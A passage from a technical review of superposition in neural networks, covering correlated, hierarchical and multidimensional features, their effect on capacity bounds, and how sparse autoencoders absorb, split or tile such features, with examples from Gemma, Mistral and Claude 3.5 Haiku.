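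Two SAEs can therefore arrange correlated latents differently while describing the same activations, and neither arrangement has to match the language model's. Costa and Tolooshams also warn that a positive value does not mean the overlap improves the reconstruction. Their results show that overlap alone is a poor measure of interference, but they do not show whether Pythia itself uses constructive interference.

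### What happens to the capacity bounds

A storage guarantee for every input with at most k active features still holds when features are correlated, but it may need to cover a larger k. In the running example, an average of 50 of the million features are on. Suppose the features form 20,000 bundles of 50, each bundle switches on as a whole, and an average of one bundle is on per input. The average is still 50 features, but about 1 input in 50 has at least four bundles on, or at least 200 features.

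Such a guarantee can also demand far more width than the data require. The table extends the earlier calculation for lists of inputs, with an allowed error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent:

| Inputs that must all be read correctly | One random direction per feature | One random direction per bundle |
|---|---|---|
| One input with four bundles on | 30,600 | 490 |
| Every combination of four bundles | 89,000 | 1,700 |
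| Every set of 200 features | 3.1 million | Impossible |

The right-hand column shows the extreme case of constructive interference, in which the 50 features in a bundle share one direction and each contributes a fiftieth of the reading. This takes very few neurons because the features in a bundle always occur together. If each bundle therefore counts as one feature instead of 50, the layer stores only 20,000 features. Real features fall somewhere between always occurring together and being fully independent.

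Lower bounds are more likely to fail when features are correlated. Garg and colleagues' bound requires accurate readouts on every sparse input, and correlated data may include only a few of these inputs. If the covariance table has rank r, then r neurons are enough for an exact linear readout, no matter how large k is. Prieto and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Wikipedia data. When they combined more lines into each sample, more words were active at once, but fewer principal components explained 95 percent of the variance.

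When features are correlated, average-case results for independent features can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Shi and colleagues derive a limit of m/n on the average R² of linear readouts, assuming uncorrelated features with equal variance. That limit would be 1/4 for the four features on one neuron, but their R² is 1. For the opposite pair at the start of this section, the formula for independent features predicts an R² of 0.99, but the true value is 0.49. Some of the average-case theorems of Borobia and colleagues also assume that every set of k features is equally likely to be active, which is not true of correlated features.

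Vompa's guarantee allows for correlated features, but it no longer applies once training places them close together. Suppose 20 related features are on, and each overlaps by +0.05 with one other feature in their cluster. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the combined interference would typically be about 0.2. Because they are all positive, it is 1, and a linear readout would show the other feature as fully on. That helps if the feature is usually on when the others are. If it is off, the network needs a bias large enough to cancel the false reading, and that bias also lowers the reading when the feature is on.

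## Mutually exclusive and hierarchical features

Some combinations of features never occur because their meanings rule them out. A token has one first letter, so "starts with S" and "starts with T" cannot both be on. A poodle is always a dog, so "poodle" is never on without "dog". Capacity proofs that cover every combination of features therefore include cases that real inputs never produce. Excluding these cases can save many neurons in storage, but it usually has little effect on the lower bound for computation. When features are hierarchical, sparse autoencoders also tend to learn a general feature that fails to activate in some specific cases, such as a "dog" feature that stays off for poodles.

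### Sharing neurons between exclusive features

Two features are mutually exclusive if they are never on at the same time. In the earlier example with two features on one neuron, the ReLU readout failed only when both were on, so it is exact for mutually exclusive features, however common they are. A linear readout still does poorly, with an R² of 1/(2(1−p)), or about 0.5 for rare features.

Exclusive features cannot simply use the same direction, because no readout could then tell which of them is on. Exclusivity rules out errors between two active features, but an active feature can still cause a false reading in an inactive one. The table shows four ways to store ten exclusive on/off features with directions of length 1. The last column gives the error from other sources that a threshold could tolerate:

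| Arrangement | Neurons | Highest reading of an inactive feature | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corners of a regular simplex | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 0.81 | 0.095 |

A simplex generalises a triangle to more dimensions. Placing features in opposite pairs halves the number of neurons without reducing the tolerance for error, while placing them on a circle saves more neurons but tolerates much less error. If each group of ten features has its own circle, 1,000 groups fit into 2,000 neurons without interfering with one another. A threshold then reads all 10,000 features correctly, even when every group has a feature on, which makes k 1,000.

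The circle works only for features that are strictly on/off and mutually exclusive. A feature at 80 percent strength would fall below the threshold. If two features with a third between them were on together, the third would have the highest reading.

### How many inputs remain

Vompa's formula for a fixed list of inputs gives a width that depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs. Exclusivity and hierarchy shorten the list. The next table applies the formula to about a million features, of which 48 are on, with an allowed error of 1/2 and a failure probability of 1 percent:

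| Permitted inputs | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| Any 48 features | 208,000 |
| At most one feature from each of 100,000 groups of 10 | 208,000 |
| One feature from each of 48 groups of about 20,800 | 191,000 |
| One path through each of 12 trees, out of 90 trees | 63,000 |

In the last row, each tree has four levels. It starts with ten general features, and each feature splits into ten more specific ones at the next level. Features with the same parent are mutually exclusive, so an active tree contributes a single path of four features, such as "animal", "mammal", "dog" and "poodle". Twelve active trees contribute 48 features.

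Exclusive groups save little because 48 nearly free choices remain. In the trees, the most specific feature on a path determines the other three, so only 12 choices remain. But the general features also make k larger. If the network stored only the most specific features, 12 would be on and about 15,600 neurons would be enough. A linear readout for "animal" would then have to add up 1,000 separate readouts and their errors.

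### ANDs that need no computing

The AND of two mutually exclusive features is always 0. The AND of "poodle" and "dog" is "poodle", which the network already has. The OR of two mutually exclusive features is their sum, which a linear readout can calculate without an extra neuron.

When exclusive groups are small, mutually exclusive pairs make up a small share of all feature pairs. If 10,000 features form 1,000 exclusive groups of ten, each group contains 45 pairs, so only 45,000 of the 49,995,000 pairs, or 0.09 percent, have an AND that is always false. Even a very large group may account for a small share. If 50,000 of a million features record which token is present, the pairs among them make up 0.25 percent of the total.

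Adler and Shavit prove their basic counting theorem for any finite set of permitted inputs, so it still applies when some combinations are impossible. Their bound for unordered sets of ANDs counts the ways to choose n' pairs from all pairs of features. Replacing "all pairs" with "pairs whose AND is not trivial" gives the following requirements for 10,000 ANDs of 10,000 features, without errors:

| Structure | Pairs with a non-trivial AND | Bits of parameters needed |
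|---|---|---|
| None | 49,995,000 | 137,290 |
| 1,000 groups of 10 | 49,950,000 | 137,280 |
| 10 groups of 1,000 | 45,000,000 | 135,800 |
| 2 groups of 5,000 | 25,000,000 | 127,300 |
| 1 group of 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The groups of ten lower the bound by 13 bits. Two groups of 5,000 make half of all pairs trivial but lower the bound by only 7 percent, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of pairs. With two layers and 8 bits per weight, this reduces the minimum width from 93 neurons to 90. The bound falls sharply only when few non-trivial pairs are left.

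A tree in which siblings are exclusive has the same effect as an exclusive group of the same size. Any two of its features are either exclusive or on the same path, so their AND is either 0 or the more specific feature. If all features belonged to one such tree, there would be no new ANDs to compute. Hierarchy without exclusive siblings rules out far fewer new ANDs. In a tree with four levels and 11,110 features, only 32,100 of about 62 million pairs lie on a common path.

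Adler and Shavit's bound for ordered lists is even less sensitive to exclusivity and hierarchy. It depends only on the number of ways to reorder one list, so exclusivity has no effect as long as the list contains only pairs that can occur. Hierarchy requires a small change to the proof, because its test inputs have exactly two features on, and any input with "poodle" on must also have "dog" on. The bound for networks without errors still holds if, for every two ANDs on the list, some permitted input gives them different values.

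The counting theorem and Vompa's formula are published theorems. The arrangements of ten features, the pair counts and the figures in the three tables are elementary consequences derived here. All the upper bounds on width still hold for the smaller set of inputs, as long as k includes the general features.

### The geometry of categories in language models

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) estimates vectors in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that records relations such as "a poodle is a dog". The paper finds that the vectors for a category's values form the corners of a simplex, and that the vectors for hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal in a particular sense.

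Nava and Wyart (2026) give an example of hierarchical features in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. The vector for "fish" has the same "animal" part but a different refinement. This fits the additive part of the sparse boolean model, with "animal" as one feature and the refinement as another.

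The simplex is weaker evidence. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors for a category's g values form a simplex with g − 1 dimensions if the model can produce every probability distribution over those values. This saves only one dimension compared with giving each value its own, so the result does not show that models pack exclusive features tightly. Almost any g random vectors also form a simplex of some shape if the space has at least g − 1 dimensions.

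The online post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer successor, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, raise a broader objection. They report that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even among concepts that should not have it. The second post extends the objection to the simplices and the larger shapes built from them.

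There is better evidence that the vectors contain hierarchical information. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether one concept falls under another by comparing how strongly their vectors point along attribute directions. The method recovered WordNet's relations with an F1 of up to 0.77 and consistently beat a random baseline.

Such information could come from word statistics alone. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often. They prove that, for a perfectly regular tree, this pattern makes the main axes of a word embedding separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In their example, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They found the same order in word2vec, a simple word-embedding method, and in the output vectors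 of Gemma 2B. The hierarchical geometry is real but only approximately orthogonal, and does not require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

Classification networks offer a clearer case of exclusive features forming a simplex. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), their class representations converge to the corners of a simplex in the final layer. The overlaps between corners of a regular simplex are all equal and slightly negative, so a ReLU can remove them. Later theoretical work found a similar structure in language models by treating next-token prediction as classification.

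### How sparse autoencoders absorb general features

A sparse autoencoder can misrepresent a hierarchy of features even if the network stores it perfectly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed this with a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, the word "short". The specific feature is never on without the general one.

Let w_1 be the direction of "starts with S" and w_2 the direction of "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The SAE has two latents, whose directions depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

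| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "starts with S" | w_1 − δw_2 | w_1 |
| 2, "short" | w_2 | w_2 + δw_1 |

At δ = 0 each latent matches one feature. As δ grows, the second latent takes over part of the first feature's direction, and the first latent responds less to "short". Each latent's value is the ReLU of its encoder direction times the activations:

| Activations | Probability | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
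|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | p_10 | 1 | 0 | w_1 |
| w_1 + w_2 | p_11 | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w_1 + (w_2 + δw_1) = w_1 + w_2 |
| 0 | 1 − p_10 − p_11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average sparsity penalty, apart from the constant λ, is

p_10 + p_11(2 − δ)

A "starts with S" latent can fail to activate on the word "short", although "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The sparsity penalty falls steadily as the degree of absorption, δ, grows to 1, where the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" at all. If the general feature is on for 25 percent of inputs and the specific one for 5 percent, raising δ from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

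The proof allows the second decoder direction to lengthen as δ grows, which some SAEs forbid. If its length must stay at 1, the latent has to be more active to compensate. The penalty on an input with both features then falls from 2 to √2 instead of to 1, so absorption still lowers the loss. The proof compares only this family of SAEs, but that is enough to show that the correct latents do not minimise the loss.

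Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. The experiment had no superposition, so interference could not have caused the absorption.

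Absorption can also be partial. When 5 percent of the specific feature's activations occurred without the general feature, the general latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. Strong positive correlation can therefore cause partial absorption even without a strict hierarchy.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a feature that is easy to check, the first letter of a token. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations and compared the classifiers with the latents of published SAEs. No SAE did as well as the classifiers.

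In one SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead. The cosine similarity between latent 1085's direction and the classifier's direction for S was 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085's activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

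The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they first deleted the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction to spell "short", although the SAE's general latent for it was off.

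Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. It was more common in SAEs that were sparser or had more latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. The measure also works only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first-letter information to a later token.

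### A flaw in the tool

Good reconstruction cannot rule out absorption, because two sparse boolean models describe the same activations. The first has the features "starts with S" and "short", which are both on for the word "short". The second has the features "starts with S but is not 'short'" and "short", with a longer direction for "short". The second model replaces a hierarchy with a mutually exclusive pair and has fewer features on. An SAE trained for sparsity will learn the second model even if the network uses the first.

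The evidence from Gemma favours the first model, since a single direction for S works for "short" as well as for other words. A latent being inactive on some input is therefore poor evidence that the network's feature is inactive there. Absorption can also merge a whole path through a hierarchy into one latent, so the number of active latents doesn't reliably indicate the number of active features.

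A latent can also appear silent because of how features are matched to latents, rather than because of absorption. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model that stored 22 of its independent features in 8 neurons. Even in a well-trained SAE, the best-matching latents for 2 of the 22 features never fired when those features were on. Bal traced this to features stored in opposite directions. Matching that ignores sign can pair a feature with the latent for the opposite feature, and that latent is silent whenever the first feature is on.

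### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced absorption by changing how they trained the SAE. They put its latents in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors at all five sizes.

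This removes much of the incentive for absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one, the first group has to reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" latent, so the "starts with S" latent must stay on. Later groups can still add specific latents, but if those latents take over the general feature, the first group's reconstruction gets worse.

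The table compares a nested SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rates come from *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite that identifies inputs where the main latents supply too little of the direction for the letter and another latent supplies much of it. The suite does not remove latents to measure their effect.

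Both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, so the difference in absorption must come from the SAEs. The nested SAE reconstructs the activations slightly less well and takes about 50 percent longer to train. Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would therefore favour the one with far more absorption.

### Synthetic data with realistic structure

First letters are unusual in having a known right answer. To test SAEs on many features at once, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built hierarchy, correlation and unequal frequencies into SynthSAEBench, the benchmark described earlier, which has 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be on only if its parent is, and at most one of a parent's children can be on at a time. Feature frequencies fall as a power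 law with rank, and random correlations link features across the whole collection.

Nested SAEs identified the features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs based on matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but identified features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but identified the features less well. These SAEs seem to have used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction, which is a reason for caution about the earlier finding that matching pursuit explains more variance in real activations.

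The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the depth of the hierarchy and the strength of the correlations. Stronger correlations raised the variance explained but slightly lowered the accuracy of the latents. Because the benchmark's features are linear by construction, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis, limit performance. SAE failures on language models therefore do not refute the hypothesis, but the benchmark cannot show that the hypothesis holds for those models.

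The hierarchy that makes the benchmark hard for SAEs would hardly change the counting bound on capacity, because only 0.34 percent of the benchmark's feature pairs belong to the same tree.

The benchmark's structure is partly guesswork. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies are. The benchmark also has no multidimensional features. It is mainly useful for checking methods against known answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to check whether three scores from tests on real models track how well SAEs recover known features.

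### Dictionaries in the shape of a tree

Nested SAEs put general latents before specific ones but do not record which latent belongs under which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent at most one parent and allows a latent that has a parent to be active only when that parent is. This prevents a specific latent from turning off its own parent, although it can still absorb a general feature elsewhere in the tree. During training, the method periodically moves inactive latents to new parents.

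Earlier work identified parents and children by checking whether one latent was nearly always on when the other was. Cao and colleagues found that this test often pairs unrelated latents. One supposed parent was on for 20 percent of tokens and had no clear meaning. Another responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly to political words, so the test identified a latent that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat" as its child.

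To fix this, they add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child is active, and require the decoder directions of both child and parent to point towards the classifier's direction. This condition correctly rejected the political latent. The resulting SAEs matched or outperformed earlier designs on absorption and found many more pairs that met both conditions.

These results make tree-structured SAEs a promising way to describe hierarchies, but the SAEs provide only weak evidence of how many hierarchies a model contains. A Tree SAE imposes the first condition on every pair it assigns, and its training loss favours the second, so some of the hierarchical structure it finds comes from the SAE itself, as some of the sparsity does in ordinary SAEs.

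## Features that need more than one dimension

The sparse boolean model gives every feature one direction and one number, which fits some properties badly. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, for example, but a scale from 1 to 7 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Language models represent the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Researchers disagree about whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features with overlapping directions. The answer affects how many features a layer appears to hold.

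### When a feature is irreducible

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow the value f_i to be a list of d numbers instead of one. The feature then has d directions, which form the columns of a table V_i, and the activations are

a = Σ V_i f_i

Any two-dimensional feature could be rewritten as two one-dimensional features, one for each coordinate, so a definition has to say when such a split is artificial. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, x and y, that meet at least one of two conditions:

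- x and y are statistically independent (the feature is separable).
- On some share of inputs y is zero, so that these values lie in a lower-dimensional slice, and all the other values lie outside the slice (the feature is a mixture).

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

A feature that combines latitude and longitude is separable into two features if knowing one gives no information about the other, even though the two usually occur together. Real places only roughly meet this condition. Land at 40 degrees south covers just a few ranges of longitude, so latitude carries some information about longitude. Whether a feature is reducible therefore depends on the data as well as on the network.

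If each of the 12 months has its own feature, the features have perpendicular directions, and only one is active at a time, then the group is a mixture. January's values lie along one line and the other months' values lie off that line, so the group reduces to 12 one-dimensional features.

A continuous circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are the cosine and sine of an angle, and each determines the other up to sign however the axes are rotated, so they are never independent. A line contains at most two points of the circle, so it holds none of the distribution. But the weekdays are only seven points, and a line through two of them holds two sevenths of the distribution. Read literally, the second condition classifies even a perfect circle of weekdays as a mixture.

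In practice, Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. One is the smallest mutual information between x and y over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The other score is the largest share of values that fits into a narrow band. They acknowledge that the resulting degree of reducibility is "possibly subjective".

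### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents whose directions had high cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined their principal components. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

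The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, but most of the other high-ranking groups have no known meaning. The researchers could not tell whether they had failed to interpret those groups, whether most multidimensional features have more than two dimensions, or whether few multidimensional features exist.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

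| Model | Weekday prompts correct, of 49 | Month prompts correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a clean circle but does no better than chance at weekday arithmetic, so a circle alone is not evidence that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 might use the circle for other predictions, or the circle might only reflect which words occur near each weekday.

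Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also showed circles on these prompts, and there is evidence that these two models use them. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

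In layer 8 of Mistral, a plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to the task. It also worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the circle is an artifact of the fitting.

The interventions show that the plane contains the information these models use about the weekday, but not that later layers treat every angle alike. A layer that read seven fixed directions in the plane and picked the strongest response would also give answers that depend on the angle.

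### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces a curved feature through an entire calculation. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the usual line width, and check whether the next word fits. On texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

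The average activations for the 150 possible counts trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear readout still recovers the count after the first layers with an R² of 0.985, as it would for a one-dimensional feature with a continuous value. Removing the six dimensions raised the model's prediction error sharply only where a line break came next. Replacing one count's position on the curve with another's changed whether the model broke the line.

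Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. The first is that representing 150 counts along a single direction requires either very large activations or very small gaps between them. Networks also rescale their activations to a standard length, so mainly the angle is left to distinguish one count from another. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but take 150 dimensions.

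The second reason is that extra dimensions help the model compare the current count with the line width. An attention head, a part of the model that compares different positions in a text, rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The cosine similarity between matching vectors is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and almost 1 after it. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. If the count and the width had only one dimension each, the comparison would multiply two numbers, and the product has no natural threshold at the end of the line.

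Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A single weighted sum can then separate words that fit from words that do not.

The vectors along the curve also interfere with each other. This is the same interference as in superposition, but between values of one feature. Nearby counts have similar vectors, the vectors of more distant counts overlap negatively, and those of still more distant counts overlap positively again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern, which they call ringing, by projecting a circle of 150 points into five dimensions.

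This is stronger evidence for a curved feature than the weekday circles are, because a single rotation acts on all the counts at once. However, it comes from one task with a known variable, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to concepts that are difficult to measure. The count is also active on most tokens of such text, so the curve is more like a dense feature with its own dimensions than a sparse feature in superposition.

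### How dictionaries cut up a curve

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents describe the character count, each covering a range such as 35 to 55 characters. They come from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers. Two or three latents are active at a time, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve that represents the count well. We should expect an SAE to divide a curve like this even if the network treats it as one feature.

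Take a circle of radius 1 and a set of latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. Latents cannot be negative, so covering the plane takes at least three. For any point on the circle, the two nearest latents give an exact reconstruction. If neighbouring latents are an angle α apart, their total activity averages (2/α)·tan(α/2), which falls as the number of latents grows:

| Latents around the circle | Average activity for exact reconstruction | Variance explained by the nearest latent alone |
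|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 82% |
| 7 | 1.07 | 94% |
| 12 | 1.02 | 98% |

Dividing a feature among more latents lowers an SAE's training loss, whether the SAE penalizes activity or limits how many latents can be active. An SAE would therefore produce separate latents for Monday and Tuesday even from a single two-dimensional feature, so these latents are not evidence that the network has separate features.

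*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between capturing a curve and tiling it. An SAE captures a curve if a fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, reconstructs every point on it. Otherwise the SAE tiles the curve with latents that each respond to one region. Tiling is called shattering when different regions use almost entirely different latents, and dilution when the active groups overlap but no small group covers the whole curve.

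They prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a curve in d dimensions if d of the latents span the right subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and no two latents overlap by more than 1/(2d−1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle, but seven latents evenly spaced around it overlap with their neighbours by 0.62, so the theorem does not cover an SAE that has already divided the circle among its latents.

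Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on 48 known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with many more, they diluted them. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. None captured the curves compactly, and reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so switched on every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

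The latents that belong to one curve can be hard to identify. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature, and compared ways of grouping them. Co-activation statistics recovered the three groups, but cosine similarity between the latents' directions did not. The test was small, but Engels and colleagues' reliance on cosine similarity in their search may be one reason they found so few interpretable circles.

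### One feature or several

Part of the dispute is about terminology. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they are linear. Features are linear if they add together and a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can be linear in this sense. It is also an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, because each point on it defines one direction with a fixed meaning. Olah suggests asking whether the model represents values between the named ones, and whether some directions are more natural than others.

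Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition could explain why the weekdays' directions overlap, but not why they form a circle in order, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. The constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found could explain the order with one-dimensional features alone, since it places months that often occur together side by side. In a later review of the Apollo Research post, a reader objected that this explanation relies mostly on the correlations, since a full list of them already contains nearly all the structure it is meant to explain.

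The two readings make different predictions:

| Test | One two-dimensional feature | Correlated one-dimensional features | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove co-activation from the training data | The circle remains | The circle disappears | Circles form without it in modular addition |
| Make the layer wider | The circle remains | The directions become perpendicular | Months became nearly perpendicular in bag-of-words networks |
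| Represent a time between two days | It lies on the arc between them | It lies on the straight line between them | It lies between them in Mistral 7B |
| Represent two values at once | Their positions blur together | Both can be read | Unclear |
| Follow the later calculation | One operation handles all values | Each value has its own weights | One rotation handles all character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |

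Prieto and colleagues propose the first test, which is harder to run on language than on arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues found that deleting every sentence that mentions two months is not enough, because other seasonal words still link the months. A convincing test would have to remove these indirect links too, or use a property without them.

For the third test, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representation of the early phrase shifted towards Sunday, and that of the late phrase towards Tuesday. Olah had cited this kind of continuity as evidence for a multidimensional feature. But a model with a separate feature for each day could produce a similar shift by partly activating both Monday and Tuesday. The midpoint of the straight line between two neighbouring days is at 90 percent of the circle's radius. Distinguishing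 such a mixture from a point on the circle therefore requires measuring the radius precisely, and the radius can also vary with the feature's strength.

The fourth test would be clearer. January and July cancel in a single plane, as do April and October, so no readout limited to that plane can tell one pair from the other. If a model can recover both months of a pair from the same activations, it must store them in more than two dimensions.

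On this evidence, the character count is best described as one curved feature, and the months in the bag-of-words networks as correlated one-dimensional features. The weekdays in language models could be either. The two causes can also combine, since a model might learn a circle from word statistics and later use it for arithmetic.

### Capacity when features fill subspaces

The most precise capacity theorems still assume one direction per feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) considers on/off features whose directions all overlap equally. It gives the exact maximum number that can be active at once if a weighted sum with a threshold must identify every combination. When features far outnumber the m neurons, this maximum is about √m/2. The paper mentions features with more dimensions but proves no results about them.

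For subspaces, Engels and colleagues use a stricter condition than a limit on the overlap of two directions: no unit vector in one feature's subspace may overlap by more than μ with any unit vector in another's. To find many such subspaces, they start from nearly perpendicular directions and group them in sets of d. Small overlaps can add up within a group, so the individual directions must overlap by no more than about μ/d, which divides the exponent in the number of features by d². Their upper limit on the number of subspaces barely depends on d. They note that if the true number were close to what this construction gives, models would be under strong pressure to represent each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

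Random subspaces show that the incentive is weaker than that. About 9^d test directions represent a d-dimensional subspace well enough that the overlap between two subspaces is at most twice the largest overlap between their test directions. Applying the earlier probability bound to all 81^d pairs of test directions gives

n ≤ exp(mμ²/16 − 2.2d)

The extra dimensions now subtract from the exponent instead of dividing it. If each feature vector has length at most 1, the width that guarantees an error below ε for every combination of k features is

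m = 16 (k/ε)² (ln n + 2.2d)

For a million two-dimensional features, this is similar to the width from bundling. For six-dimensional features, it is about a fifth as large.

On typical inputs, extra dimensions add even less to the required width. With random subspaces, an active feature of length 1 spreads its interference in the same way whatever its dimension, so extra dimensions increase only the number of readouts. For a million features with 50 active, the width from Vompa's formula rises from the earlier 7,600 neurons to 7,900 with two dimensions per feature and 8,400 with six.

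Precision costs far more than dimensions. If a circle of radius 1 holds g evenly spaced values, a readout can tell neighbours apart only if the error is below sin(π/g). The alternative is to cut the circle into g on/off features, each with its own random direction. The next table compares the two for a million such properties, again with 50 active:

| Values per property | Tolerated error on a circle | Width with circles | Width with one direction per value |
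|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.43 | 10,500 | 8,400 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 29,600 | 8,600 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 4.5 million | 9,600 |

Cutting each property into g separate values multiplies the number of features by g, but only one value of each property is on at a time, so k stays at 50. For sparse properties, separate directions therefore need less width than a circle, which counts against the idea that a network would use a plain circle just to save space. A circle makes more sense if the network calculates with it, since one rotation replaces a separate rule for every pair of values. It also makes sense for a dense property with its own dimensions, where a circle needs 2 dimensions and separate directions need g. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a compromise, because its six dimensions leave more room between 150 values than a flat circle would.

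The same activations can thus contain 1 million, 7 million or 150 million features, depending on how finely someone divides the circles. The count has no definite meaning until the division is fixed, and SAEs of different sizes will divide the circles differently.

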